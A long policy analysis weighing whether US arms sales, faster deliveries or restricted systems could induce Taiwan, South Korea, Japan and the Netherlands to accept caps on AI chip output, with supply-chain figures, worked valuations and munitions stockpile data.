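# US arms sales and restricted weapons as payment for allied limits on AI chip production

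## The proposed exchange: weapons for limits on AI chip output

The United States is the world's largest arms exporter, and its customers include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those four also make most of the advanced processors, memory and manufacturing machines behind the most capable AI models. Some researchers who think AI development is moving dangerously fast have proposed limiting world production of AI chips. The governments with legal authority over the factories would have to agree, and they would give up income and, in Taiwan's case, perhaps some protection, so Washington would have to offer something in return. Weapons are one option, because the United States has not yet delivered all the arms it has sold its partners and withholds some systems from nearly every country.

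### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Manufacturers usually package it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that they can feed it data very quickly. The American company NVIDIA designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. A foundry, a company that makes chips for others, prints NVIDIA's circuits onto silicon. A memory maker supplies the HBM, and a packaging plant joins it to the processor.

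Taiwan's part is the largest. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC third with 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多!全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap power controllers, so they understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90%. TSMC also dominates packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative of comparable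 scale or yield to CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processor and memory.

South Korea makes most of the memory. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) put SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18% (the estimates sum to 101%). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that it did so in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The order matters little for a negotiator, since both firms fall under Korean law. Micron is only a partial alternative to them, and it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

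The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Japan supplies many separate inputs, so its position is harder to express as a single share. Tokyo Electron builds machines that coat and develop the silicon wafers, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make photoresists (the light-sensitive chemicals that take the pattern), Hoya makes blanks for the masks that carry the pattern, and Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make the wafers.

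Few strategic industries are as concentrated as the AI supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

### What an output cap would limit, and who could block it

An output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much total AI computing power, factories may produce in a period. A cap on the number of chips still lets manufacturers make each chip more powerful, while a cap on total computing power requires an agreed way to measure it. Either cap could exempt phone and car chips. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

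A cap near present output would constrain production immediately because demand already exceeds supply. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributed record foundry revenue partly to a continuing shortage of advanced capacity for AI processors.

The case for a cap starts from the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that fewer new chips would slow the growth of the largest training runs and give regulators time to put safety evaluations in place. Scher and colleagues worry more about "breakout", in which a state abandons an agreement and uses its accumulated chips to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. The fewer chips and factories a state has, the longer breakout takes. They suggest it might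 take a decade or more if the world had dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain.

An ally asked to accept a cap could raise difficult objections. A cap limits only new chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips already in the world. Better algorithms also weaken a cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a constant supply of chips would yield steadily more capable models. An ally could also point to China, where the chipmaker SMIC's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter, though 蘇 attributes the growth largely to consumer electronics, supporting chips and memory orders, not to AI processors.

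The four governments could obstruct a cap on AI chip output to different degrees. A finished AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so limiting any one of them limits the total. Taipei or Seoul could in principle hold down world output alone, but neither would want to restrain its own firms while the other's took the orders. Samsung could compete for logic orders because it runs a foundry as well as memory plants. The Netherlands and Japan could undo a cap more slowly, by equipping and supplying new factories in places that had not agreed to it. ASML has the most influence over future capacity, because machines already installed keep printing chips. Japanese suppliers also affect existing factories, which use up photoresist and constantly need more.

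Chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and on tools from American firms such as Applied Materials and KLA, so the United States could coerce allies by threatening to cut off supply. But a cap requires years of inspections inside the plants with the host government's help, and threats are a poor way to secure that cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a complete halt to production technically feasible because so few plants exist, but they set aside questions of commerce and sovereignty, which affect what an ally would want in return for its consent.

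### Production in the published proposals

Most proposals for an international AI agreement don't cap chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that two include production caps and six provide for tracking what chip factories make.

One of the two is the draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligence. In it, the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and gathers AI chips into monitored data centres. Under Article VI, chip factories could keep working while inspectors followed new chips from the fabrication of logic and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. Production would stop only where such monitoring was not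 in place. The article's last paragraph allows an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit total annual production to a level that leaves room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues also propose a harsher fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They would rather avoid a ban because the world would lose useful applications.

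Under the draft, members could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, but every sale of chipmaking equipment would need a consensus of the Executive Council, so Beijing could veto an ASML shipment to South Korea. Chip-producing states would have no assured seat on the council, although Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI may join it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes a possible path in which the United States and China negotiate first and other countries join later. Taiwan's diplomatic status makes signing difficult, so Scher and colleagues borrow from nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

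Al Ramiah and colleagues propose standing production quotas. The United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would each set quotas for their own manufacturers and coordinate them through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". A company would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. It would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipments. The proposal is modelled on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and on the coordination of oil output by OPEC, the exporters' cartel. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists possible measures that include a maximum number of chips, enforced through inspections, and the verified shutdown of whole factories.

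The proposals are thin on what the producers would get in return. Scher and colleagues mention benefits such as "security" and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions where stronger incentives prove necessary. They also count as an incentive that members could keep making and owning chips without a hostile response from other states. To a government whose companies already make the chips, that would look more like the removal of a threat than a reward. Belfield offers access to advanced AI chips, which is worth much to a country that has to import them and far less to Taiwan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) leaves benefit sharing out of scope. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to buying a reduction in output. They cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government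 used subsidies and penalties to make farmers grow less, and suggest a similar mix for chipmakers. However, the money would go to companies, while the consent has to come from governments.

No published proposal appears to offer arms in exchange for an output cap, so the idea remains hypothetical. The omission is easy to understand in MIRI's design, because China would lead the coalition jointly with the United States and routinely objects to American arms sales to Taiwan. An arms offer would fit better in a cap agreed among allies, along the lines of the Chip Producers Alliance, but such a cap would not cover China's own factories.

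### How a Foreign Military Sale proceeds

What the US could offer allies depends on how it sells weapons. Through its Foreign Military Sales (FMS) programme, the US government buys weapons from manufacturers and sells them to other governments. Allies can also buy directly from American companies under export licences, but many of the largest purchases go through FMS.

The buyer first submits a written request for particular equipment. US officials work out what they could supply and roughly what it would cost, and they decide whether the sale suits American policy. If the sale is large enough, US law requires the administration to send Congress a formal notice, called a congressional notification, before concluding it. The notice describes the weapons and gives an estimated value, usually a ceiling, and Congress has a fixed period in which to object. The notification does not commit the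 buyer to purchase anything, and some sales shrink after this point while a few never happen.

The next step is the Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA), the signed government-to-government contract that sets the price, the terms and an estimated schedule. The schedule's looseness matters to anyone bargaining over delivery dates, because the standard terms oblige the United States only to make its best efforts, and the buyer cannot claim a penalty if the weapons arrive late. After the buyer signs and makes its first payment, a US military service places a manufacturing contract, often together with an order of its own. Production of missiles and aircraft can take years, since the same line serves American forces and several foreign customers. Delivery is the last step, with training and spare parts provided at the same time or later.

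A sale can stall at any of these stages, and the remedy depends on which one. The White House has not notified Congress of roughly $14 billion of arms for Taiwan (the "held package"), and a political decision would be enough to move it forward. Taiwan also has a backlog worth tens of billions of dollars. This backlog is the full notified value of all arms sales that have been notified to Congress but not yet fully delivered. Much of it is waiting on contracts and production lines, which a political decision alone cannot speed up.

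### Three kinds of offer

The United States could offer an ally earlier delivery of weapons it has already bought, approval of new sales, or access to restricted systems. These offers differ in what the ally gains and how soon.

Washington could offer earlier delivery by speeding up the last stages of a sale. It could pay for more production capacity, move the ally up the queue or hand over weapons from its own stocks. The ally already expects these weapons, so it would gain only time, but that time may be worth a great deal to a government that fears an attack within a few years. Once the weapons have arrived, Washington cannot easily take them back.

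Approving a new sale is an early step in the process and can happen fast, since a president can notify Congress of a sale within days. But the ally receives nothing for years and still pays for the weapons. Unless Washington also lends or grants the money, it is offering permission to buy and a place at the back of the production queue.

A restricted system is a weapon or military technology that the United States sells or shares with few or no other states. Examples include the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range of more than 1,000 miles, and naval nuclear propulsion, the reactor technology that lets a submarine stay submerged for months. The United States has shared nuclear propulsion with Britain since 1958 and agreed to share it with Australia under AUKUS, the security partnership that the three countries announced in 2021. Access to a restricted system can give an ally something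 that no other supplier will sell it. Nuclear propulsion also takes the longest to deliver, because it requires a separate agreement under US atomic energy law and, for most buyers, shipyards and trained crews they do not yet have.

The net value of each offer is a better measure of its worth than the list price of the weapons. Net value is how much the ally thinks the offer adds to its baseline, minus what the ally pays for it. The baseline is what the ally would receive, and when, if it refused the deal. A missile that Japan would have received in the same month anyway adds nothing, whatever it costs.

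## Comparing the value of the weapons with the cost of a cap

To set an arms offer against an output cap, a negotiator can write the offer's net value as a formula:

Net value of an offer = (security with the offer − security in the baseline) − (payments with the offer − payments in the baseline)

Each term is the ally's own estimate, in money, with later years discounted. If Taiwan pays $4 billion for rocket launchers that it could not otherwise get and values at $4 billion, the net value is zero. Early delivery of weapons already on order does not change the payments. A gift raises the net value by the full price, because the ally pays that much less.

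The ally should accept if the net value is greater than what the cap would cost it:

Cost of a cap = lost profit before tax + lost wages and supplier income + lost protection

Lost tax is not counted separately because it is already included in lost pre-tax profit. Lost wages count only where workers cannot earn as much elsewhere. A cap could also reduce investment. TSMC set a 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion and is building 13 plants in Taiwan, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If a cap led it to cancel one of those plants, TSMC would lose the profits the plant would have earned but keep the money it would have spent on construction. The builders and toolmakers would lose the orders.

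Protection is the hardest term to estimate. The "silicon shield" is the belief that Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack. *TSMC*, by the asset manager Lombard Odier, gives the usual reason, which is that the factories are too valuable to destroy. Dismantling factories under a cap would weaken the shield. A cap that left them running below capacity might not, since the world would depend on Taiwan as much as before and each chip would be scarcer. How much the shield protects anyone is also uncertain, because Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are mostly political. The worked example below leaves protection out, and the end of the section returns to it.

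### What the chip companies earn now

Profits have grown so fast that figures from even a year ago are misleading. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* that TSMC took in $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* puts its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, at 58.7%, which gives an operating profit of about $27 billion.

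The memory makers earn far more. Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) on revenue of 147.1 trillion won in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80%.

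ASML sold €11.7 billion of equipment and services in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net profit of €5 billion (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the full year (金融界, 2026, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*). Tokyo Electron is smaller, with sales of ¥2.43 trillion (about $16 billion) and an operating profit of ¥697 billion in the year to March 2025. The boom in chip equipment since then has probably raised both.

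The arms sales are small compared with these figures. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) puts Taiwan's entire backlog at $30.16 billion, only slightly more than TSMC's operating profit for the quarter. The two Korean firms' chip profits that quarter were nearly five times as large.

### A worked example for Taiwan

The example compares a cut in TSMC's AI chip output with two possible arms offers. It rests on these assumptions:

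- AI chips bring in 30% of TSMC's 2026 revenue.
- AI chips earn an operating margin of 58%, about the company's average.
- The cap cuts AI chip output by 30% and lasts ten years, and without it sales would have stayed at their 2026 level.
- Chip prices do not change, and TSMC finds no other use for the idle capacity.
- Taiwan discounts future years at 5%.

The 30% share needs the most explanation. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives 2025 revenue as $122 billion, with a "high-teens" percentage, or about $22 billion, from AI accelerators. AlphaSense's summary of the October 2026 call puts expected 2026 growth at around 44%, which would bring total revenue to about $176 billion. TSMC's quarterly results and fourth-quarter forecast add up to the same figure.

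TSMC has not published the AI share of its revenue for 2026, but its forecasts and results suggest that AI accelerators will bring in between about $35 billion and $68 billion. The low figure assumes that accelerator revenue grows at the rate TSMC expects between 2024 and 2029, in the mid-to-high fifties per cent a year. The high figure assumes that accelerators account for all of this year's growth in high-performance computing, a broader category that includes AI chips and has grown faster than that forecast might suggest. The 30% assumption gives $53 billion, near the middle of the range.

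Under these assumptions, TSMC earns about $31 billion a year in operating profit from AI chips. The cap would reduce its revenue by $16 billion a year and its profit by $9.2 billion a year. The profit lost over ten years has a present value of $71 billion.

Operating profit is a better measure here than net income, which investment gains can distort. TSMC's net income for the second quarter included NT$63 billion (about $2 billion) of gains on its shares in Vanguard, another chipmaker.

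#### One large sale, two years sooner

Taiwan has a $4.05 billion order for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and its missiles. O'Connor and colleagues link the order to a Taiwanese procurement contract with an estimated completion date of December 2032. If Washington brought the whole delivery forward to December 2030, the present value of the weapons would rise from about $3.02 billion to $3.33 billion at a 5% discount rate. This assumes that Taiwan values the weapons at their price and that its payments stay the same. Earlier delivery would therefore be worth about $0.3 billion, compared with a loss of $9.2 billion in each year of the cap.

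A different discount rate would not make the offer worth accepting. A more impatient government gains more from each year saved but places less value on anything that happens in 2030, so the gain peaks at about $0.6 billion, at a rate of 22%. To justify the ten-year cap at the 5% rate, Taiwan would have to value the launchers and missiles at roughly 230 times what it is paying.

#### The whole backlog at twice its price

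A deliberately generous estimate assumes that Taiwan values everything in the backlog at $60.3 billion, double the price, and that all of the weapons would arrive at once with the deal and none would ever arrive without it. After Taiwan paid the $30.16 billion price, the offer would be worth about $30 billion, enough to cover the lost profit for a little under four years. Even if Taiwan had already paid for everything, so that the full $60.3 billion counted as gain, the weapons would cover less than ten years of lost profit.

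The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lost profit per year | Present value over ten years | Does the generous case cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.2 billion | $71 billion | No |
| AI chips are 20% of revenue | $6.1 billion | $47 billion | No |
| AI chips are 39% of revenue | $11.8 billion | $91 billion | No |
| The cap cuts output by 10% | $3.1 billion | $24 billion | Yes |
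| Only losses to Taiwan's treasury and resident shareholders count | $3.9 billion | $30 billion | About even |
| Chip prices rise by 25% | About zero | About zero | Yes |

The HIMARS offer falls short in every row except the last. The generous case does better, but it wrongly assumes that Taiwan would not otherwise get the weapons, some of which are already arriving. The first two of Taiwan's 66 new F-16 fighters landed in October 2026. If the whole backlog were due in two years and Washington delivered it today, the gain would be $5.6 billion, which is less than one year of lost profit, even if Taiwan valued the weapons at twice their price.

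The example probably understates the cost of a long cap because it ignores growth. At TSMC's forecast rate, its revenue from AI accelerators would reach roughly $130 billion in 2029. A freeze at the 2026 level would cost TSMC nothing in its first year, but in 2029 it would cost about $77 billion in revenue and $45 billion in profit, nearly five times the yearly loss in the example. A negotiator should therefore ask which years a cap covers before asking how deep the cut is.

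### How higher prices could pay for the cap

The answer depends most on the assumption about prices. When producers sell less of something buyers badly want, the price goes up. With output down 30%, TSMC would recover all its lost profit by raising AI chip prices 25% if its costs fell in proportion to output. If its costs did not fall at all, it would need to raise them 43%.

Increases of that size are plausible. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reported that SK Hynix's managers told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply, and that its memory production was in effect sold out through 2029. Samsung's memory revenue was 427% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, attributes the company's record results partly to rising prices. No memory maker could have expanded its factories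 that fast, so memory makers have already seen how much buyers will pay when supply is tight.

TSMC has been more restrained, and told investors in January that its pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic". It could charge more, since NVIDIA sells finished AI chips for several times what it pays to have them made.

TSMC could also put some idle capacity to other uses. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accelerators could take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. A cap would let makers of phone chips and ordinary processors take some of it back, though TSMC warned in July that demand from price-sensitive consumer markets was weak.

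If a cap raised chip prices enough, the allies might not need weapons in return. They would be running something close to a cartel, and each government would worry mainly that another ally's factories might exceed the cap. American chip designers and cloud companies would pay higher prices and would probably lobby Washington against the deal. An arms offer would matter more if the cap came with price controls, or if long contracts stopped the producers from charging more. SK Hynix has signed supply agreements, usually for five years, with 14 large customers. The agreements cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and keep prices within an agreed range. A cap could also force the company to break some of its delivery promises.

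### The four allies compared

The table shows what each ally would limit, how much business it has at stake, and where else it could get weapons. The sales figures cover all of each company's products in the category, so they are upper bounds on the sales a cap could affect.

| Ally | What it would limit | Yearly sales exposed | Unmet military needs | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced processors and packaging | TSMC: about $176 billion, of which AI chips perhaps $53 billion | Air defence, anti-ship missiles, drones and rockets, much of it on order but undelivered | Its own missile and drone makers; almost no other government will sell to it |
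| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix memory: about $740 billion at the third-quarter rate, with HBM only a part | Nuclear-powered submarines and their fuel, surveillance of North Korea | A large arms industry of its own; European firms |
| Japan | Wafer-processing machines, photoresist, wafers | Tokyo Electron: about $16 billion in the year to March 2025 | Long-range missiles, interceptors | Its own missile makers; Britain and Italy for its next fighter |
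| Netherlands | Lithography machines | ASML: €44 billion to €45 billion | Air-defence missiles, long-range strike, larger ammunition stocks | France, Germany, Norway, Israel |

South Korea has the most revenue at stake but might lose little from a cap on HBM alone. Its companies could move production from HBM to ordinary memory, which is also scarce and very profitable, so they would lose only the difference in profit. A cap on all advanced memory would cost far more, and it would also affect phones and computers, which the published proposals are meant to spare.

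A cap that has a mild effect on Taiwan could severely hurt equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, because their sales depend on how fast chipmakers expand. If chipmakers add 20% to their capacity each year and replace 5% of their machines, they buy machines equal to 25% of their existing capacity. If a cap then freezes their output, they need only the replacements, and equipment orders fall by 80% even though no factory has closed.

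The most obvious offer to Japan is faster delivery of its delayed Tomahawk missiles. South Korea wants help with nuclear-powered submarines, which it can't simply buy elsewhere. Taiwan has the fewest alternative suppliers of the four. France sold Taiwan fighters and frigates in the 1990s, but Beijing punishes governments that sell it major weapons, and few would now take the risk.

### The Netherlands

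The Netherlands is the hardest of the four to pay in weapons. It has great influence over future chip production through ASML, but it belongs to NATO, has no border with Russia, and buys arms from several European countries.

The Netherlands' largest American weapons purchase is the F-35 fighter. The Dutch air force had already ordered 52 by 2024, when it retired its last F-16s and the government announced six more F-35s. Most of the original 52 have arrived, so faster delivery would gain the Netherlands little. The country will depend on the United States for the aircraft's software, spare parts and upgrades for decades, and no European manufacturer yet makes a comparable fighter. But the Netherlands already expects that support, so a promise to continue it would offer nothing new. A threat to withdraw it would be coercion and would alarm every other country that flies the F-35.

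The Tomahawk would be a better candidate if the Dutch did not already have approval to buy it. In April 2025 the US State Department approved the sale of up to 175 missiles for Dutch frigates at an estimated $2.19 billion, without asking for any limit on ASML in return. Washington could still offer earlier delivery. France makes a naval cruise missile, but it does not fit the American launchers on the Dutch frigates. In 2025 the Dutch navy dropped the Tomahawk from its plans for new submarines, which a French company is building, and turned to a Norwegian missile.

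The Netherlands' greatest need is air defence. It gave Ukraine parts of its Patriot system, an American weapon that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and has ordered replacements. It has also joined Germany and other European countries in ordering a version of the Patriot interceptor that will be made in Germany. For shorter ranges it chose systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, although one of them fires American missiles. Denmark chose a Franco-Italian system, SAMP/T, over Patriot in 2025. Only the United States supplies the newest Patriot interceptor, and many countries want it. Earlier delivery of those interceptors is probably the most useful thing the United States could offer the Netherlands, but the Dutch could do without it.

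If, for illustration, half of ASML's 2026 sales depend on the expansion of AI chip production and a freeze cuts those orders by 80%, as in the example above, ASML would lose about €18 billion of sales a year. At its third-quarter net margin of 43%, that is about €7.6 billion of annual profit, more than three times the estimated price of the entire Tomahawk sale. ASML told investors in October that some customers had begun discussing orders for 2029 and 2030, so it could identify buyers it might lose.

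The Dutch government values ASML's growth highly. When the company complained in 2024 about conditions at home and considered expanding abroad, the government put together €2.5 billion for housing, transport, education and the power grid around Eindhoven, where ASML is based. That is more than the Tomahawks are expected to cost, and it only improved the chance that ASML would keep growing in the Netherlands.

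However, the Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports to China under American pressure without receiving weapons in exchange. Those controls cost ASML less than an output cap would, because other customers wanted its machines. Still, they suggest that security arguments and pressure over American components have persuaded the Dutch government before, and that a shared rule binding all four producers might persuade it more than missiles would.

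### Who loses money and who receives the weapons

The calculations so far treat each country as a single buyer and seller, but the defence ministry would receive the weapons while companies, shareholders, workers and the finance ministry would bear the losses. A defence minister might welcome a deal that the economy minister opposed, and the companies would have no reason to support it.

Much of TSMC's loss would fall outside Taiwan, because foreign investors own roughly 70% of the company. Of the $9.2 billion lost each year in the worked example, Taiwan's treasury would lose about $1.6 billion in corporate tax, assuming a rate of 17.5%, the middle of the range TSMC expects for 2026. Shareholders living in Taiwan would lose $2.3 billion and foreign shareholders $5.3 billion. The cap would cost much less if Taiwan's government counted only domestic losses, which is why the generous case breaks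 even in that row of the table. Lost wages and lost orders for Taiwanese suppliers would add to the domestic cost.

In South Korea, the losses would be more visible to the public. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, and Samsung is paying 30 trillion won in dividends for the third quarter. On the day SK Hynix published its results, its shares rose almost 11% and the country's main share index rose more than 6%. The state pension fund is among the largest shareholders in both companies. SK Hynix workers also have a direct stake, because the company agreed in 2025 to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses. At the third-quarter rate, that would be more than 8 trillion won ($6 billion) a quarter.

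The allied government would receive weapons for its armed forces, but it would have to compensate these groups with money. It would have to pay them every year that the cap lasted, whereas each weapon is delivered only once. To make up TSMC's after-tax loss in the example, Taiwan would need about $7.6 billion a year, equal to a quarter of the NT$950 billion (about $30 billion) defence budget that its government proposed for 2026. It would also be collecting less tax from TSMC.

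A government could sell permits to produce AI chips and use the income to support suppliers and workers. Companies would pay for the permits if the cap pushed up chip prices, but they would lose the extra profit from those higher prices and would prefer to receive the permits free.

The United States could also give weapons away instead of selling them. If it paid the $4.05 billion for Taiwan's HIMARS order, Taipei could spend the savings on compensation, which would cover about half of TSMC's after-tax loss for one year. The gift would work mainly as a cash payment, and Congress might ask why it should pay through a weapons budget.

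### When survival matters more than revenue

The strongest objection to these calculations is that a government facing invasion values a weapon by the damage it could prevent rather than by its price. If the weapon helps prevent a war, that damage could be many times the price.

Taiwan's economy produces roughly $900 billion a year, and this calculation assumes that an invasion would cost Taiwan the equivalent of ten years' output, or $9 trillion. The early HIMARS delivery, worth $0.3 billion in the first calculation, would then cover the cost of the whole ten-year cap if it lowered the chance of invasion by a total of about one percentage point over the two years gained. Nobody can measure one weapon's effect on Beijing's decisions that precisely, so one official in Taipei could reasonably estimate an effect of that size and another an effect a tenth as large.

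The same reasoning makes the silicon shield matter more. If a cap raised the yearly chance of invasion by a tenth of a percentage point, the added risk would have an expected cost to Taiwan of $9 billion a year, about as much as the lost profit. Small disagreements about deterrence can therefore determine whether the trade benefits Taiwan. Chip revenue also helps pay for defence. At the rates used above, TSMC would owe about $18 billion in tax on its 2026 operating profit, well over half of Taiwan's proposed defence budget.

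A weapon is most likely to be worth more than its price when money alone can't buy it. Taiwan can't get more launchers quickly, because production is slow and few other governments will sell to it. If it could, it could pay for them out of its chip revenue and would have no reason to accept a cap. The same applies to South Korea and nuclear propulsion, which has no market price. Weapons that an ally could get elsewhere, including most of what the Netherlands needs, are worth little more than their price.

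Taiwan's politics weakens the claim that it would put arms above everything else. Its legislature was deadlocked for part of 2026 over a special budget for weapons that Washington had already agreed to sell, and O'Connor and colleagues list an air-defence system among the purchases the dispute apparently held up. The parties argued over cost and terms, as legislators do over ordinary spending, even though the purchases required no sacrifice from TSMC.

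## What the United States can deliver, and who would wait longer

Any missile the United States promises an ally must come from its stockpiles or from new production. The 2026 war with Iran emptied many of those stockpiles, and production still runs at a pace suited to the small orders of earlier years.

*Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that new missiles take about 52 months from budget to final delivery. Congress has to pass a budget, and the Pentagon has to negotiate a contract. The first missile arrives 36 months or more after that, and the factory needs another year to finish the batch. A president who offers an ally extra missiles for 2028 can therefore only provide ones that somebody has already ordered. CNAS (2025), another Washington research institute, recommends that the State Department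 reform Foreign Military Sales so that allies get weapons sooner, but simpler paperwork shortens only the months before the contract.

### What the war with Iran used up

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire began in April after 39 days of fighting. US forces relied heavily on four weapons that would also matter in a war with China: Tomahawks, Precision Strike Missiles, Patriot interceptors and THAAD interceptors. The Precision Strike Missile hits ground targets more than 500 kilometres away and fits the HIMARS launcher. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) intercepts missiles at longer range and higher altitude than Patriot.

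| Weapon | US stock before the war | Used in the 39 days | Return to pre-war stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | About 3,000 | More than 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | 1,060 to 1,430 | Late 2029 or after |
| THAAD interceptor | About 360 | 190 to 290 | End of 2029 |
| Precision Strike Missile | Small, since deliveries began only in 2023 | About 45% of stock | By mid-2027 |

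The stock and usage figures are CSIS estimates that *Media Monitor* (2026) took from an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The Tomahawk stock is calculated from the estimate that US forces fired about a third of it. The recovery dates are based mainly on Pentagon delivery schedules, which Mark Cancian and Park compiled for CSIS in May (*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*).

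The actual inventories are secret, and estimates of them change. By July CSIS had raised its estimate of the pre-war THAAD stock from about 360 to 452, of which 234 to 278 remained, according to Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock*. One Army official reportedly said that US forces had fired all their Precision Strike Missiles, but other officials denied it. Recovery times are also uncertain. Small Wars Journal repeats a CSIS estimate of about three and a half years for Patriot, while Cancian estimated four or five years for Patriot and Tomahawk in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026).

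The drain on US munitions continued after the ceasefire. Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that fewer than 840 Patriot interceptors remained on 27 July. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran that month because of the interceptor shortage, and the Pentagon has moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026).

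CSIS's latest count, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), came out in November, while Trump was considering whether to resume the war with Iran. It found enough munitions to fight Iran again but cause for "great concern" about a war with China, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). Interceptors are in the worst state, with about two-thirds of the Patriots and half of the THAADs gone, and no other weapon can replace them against ballistic missiles. The United States has plenty of cheaper weapons for ground attack, but their range is under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*), so aircraft would have to fly into Chinese air defences to use them.

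Nine days after the CSIS update, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *DOD Munitions*. GAO found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking missile production and funding to what its forces need, and no office in charge of fixing the shortages. The Pentagon also does not regularly check its central munitions database against the services' own records. *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026) adds that a council the Pentagon set up in July 2025 to speed up missile production still had no signed charter in November 2026. A negotiator promising Japan a hundred missiles would struggle to find one official who could say how that would affect everyone else's supply.

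### What the factories make now

The Pentagon ordered an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade. Raytheon, which builds them all, has recently made fewer than 200 a year for all customers. Its parent company, RTX, plans to raise capacity above 1,000 a year and in August 2026 signed a $22.9 billion contract to do so, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*. The Pentagon has asked Congress for 1,049 Tomahawks in fiscal year 2027, up from 57 the year before. Park expects the Navy's share of that order to begin arriving in March 2030.

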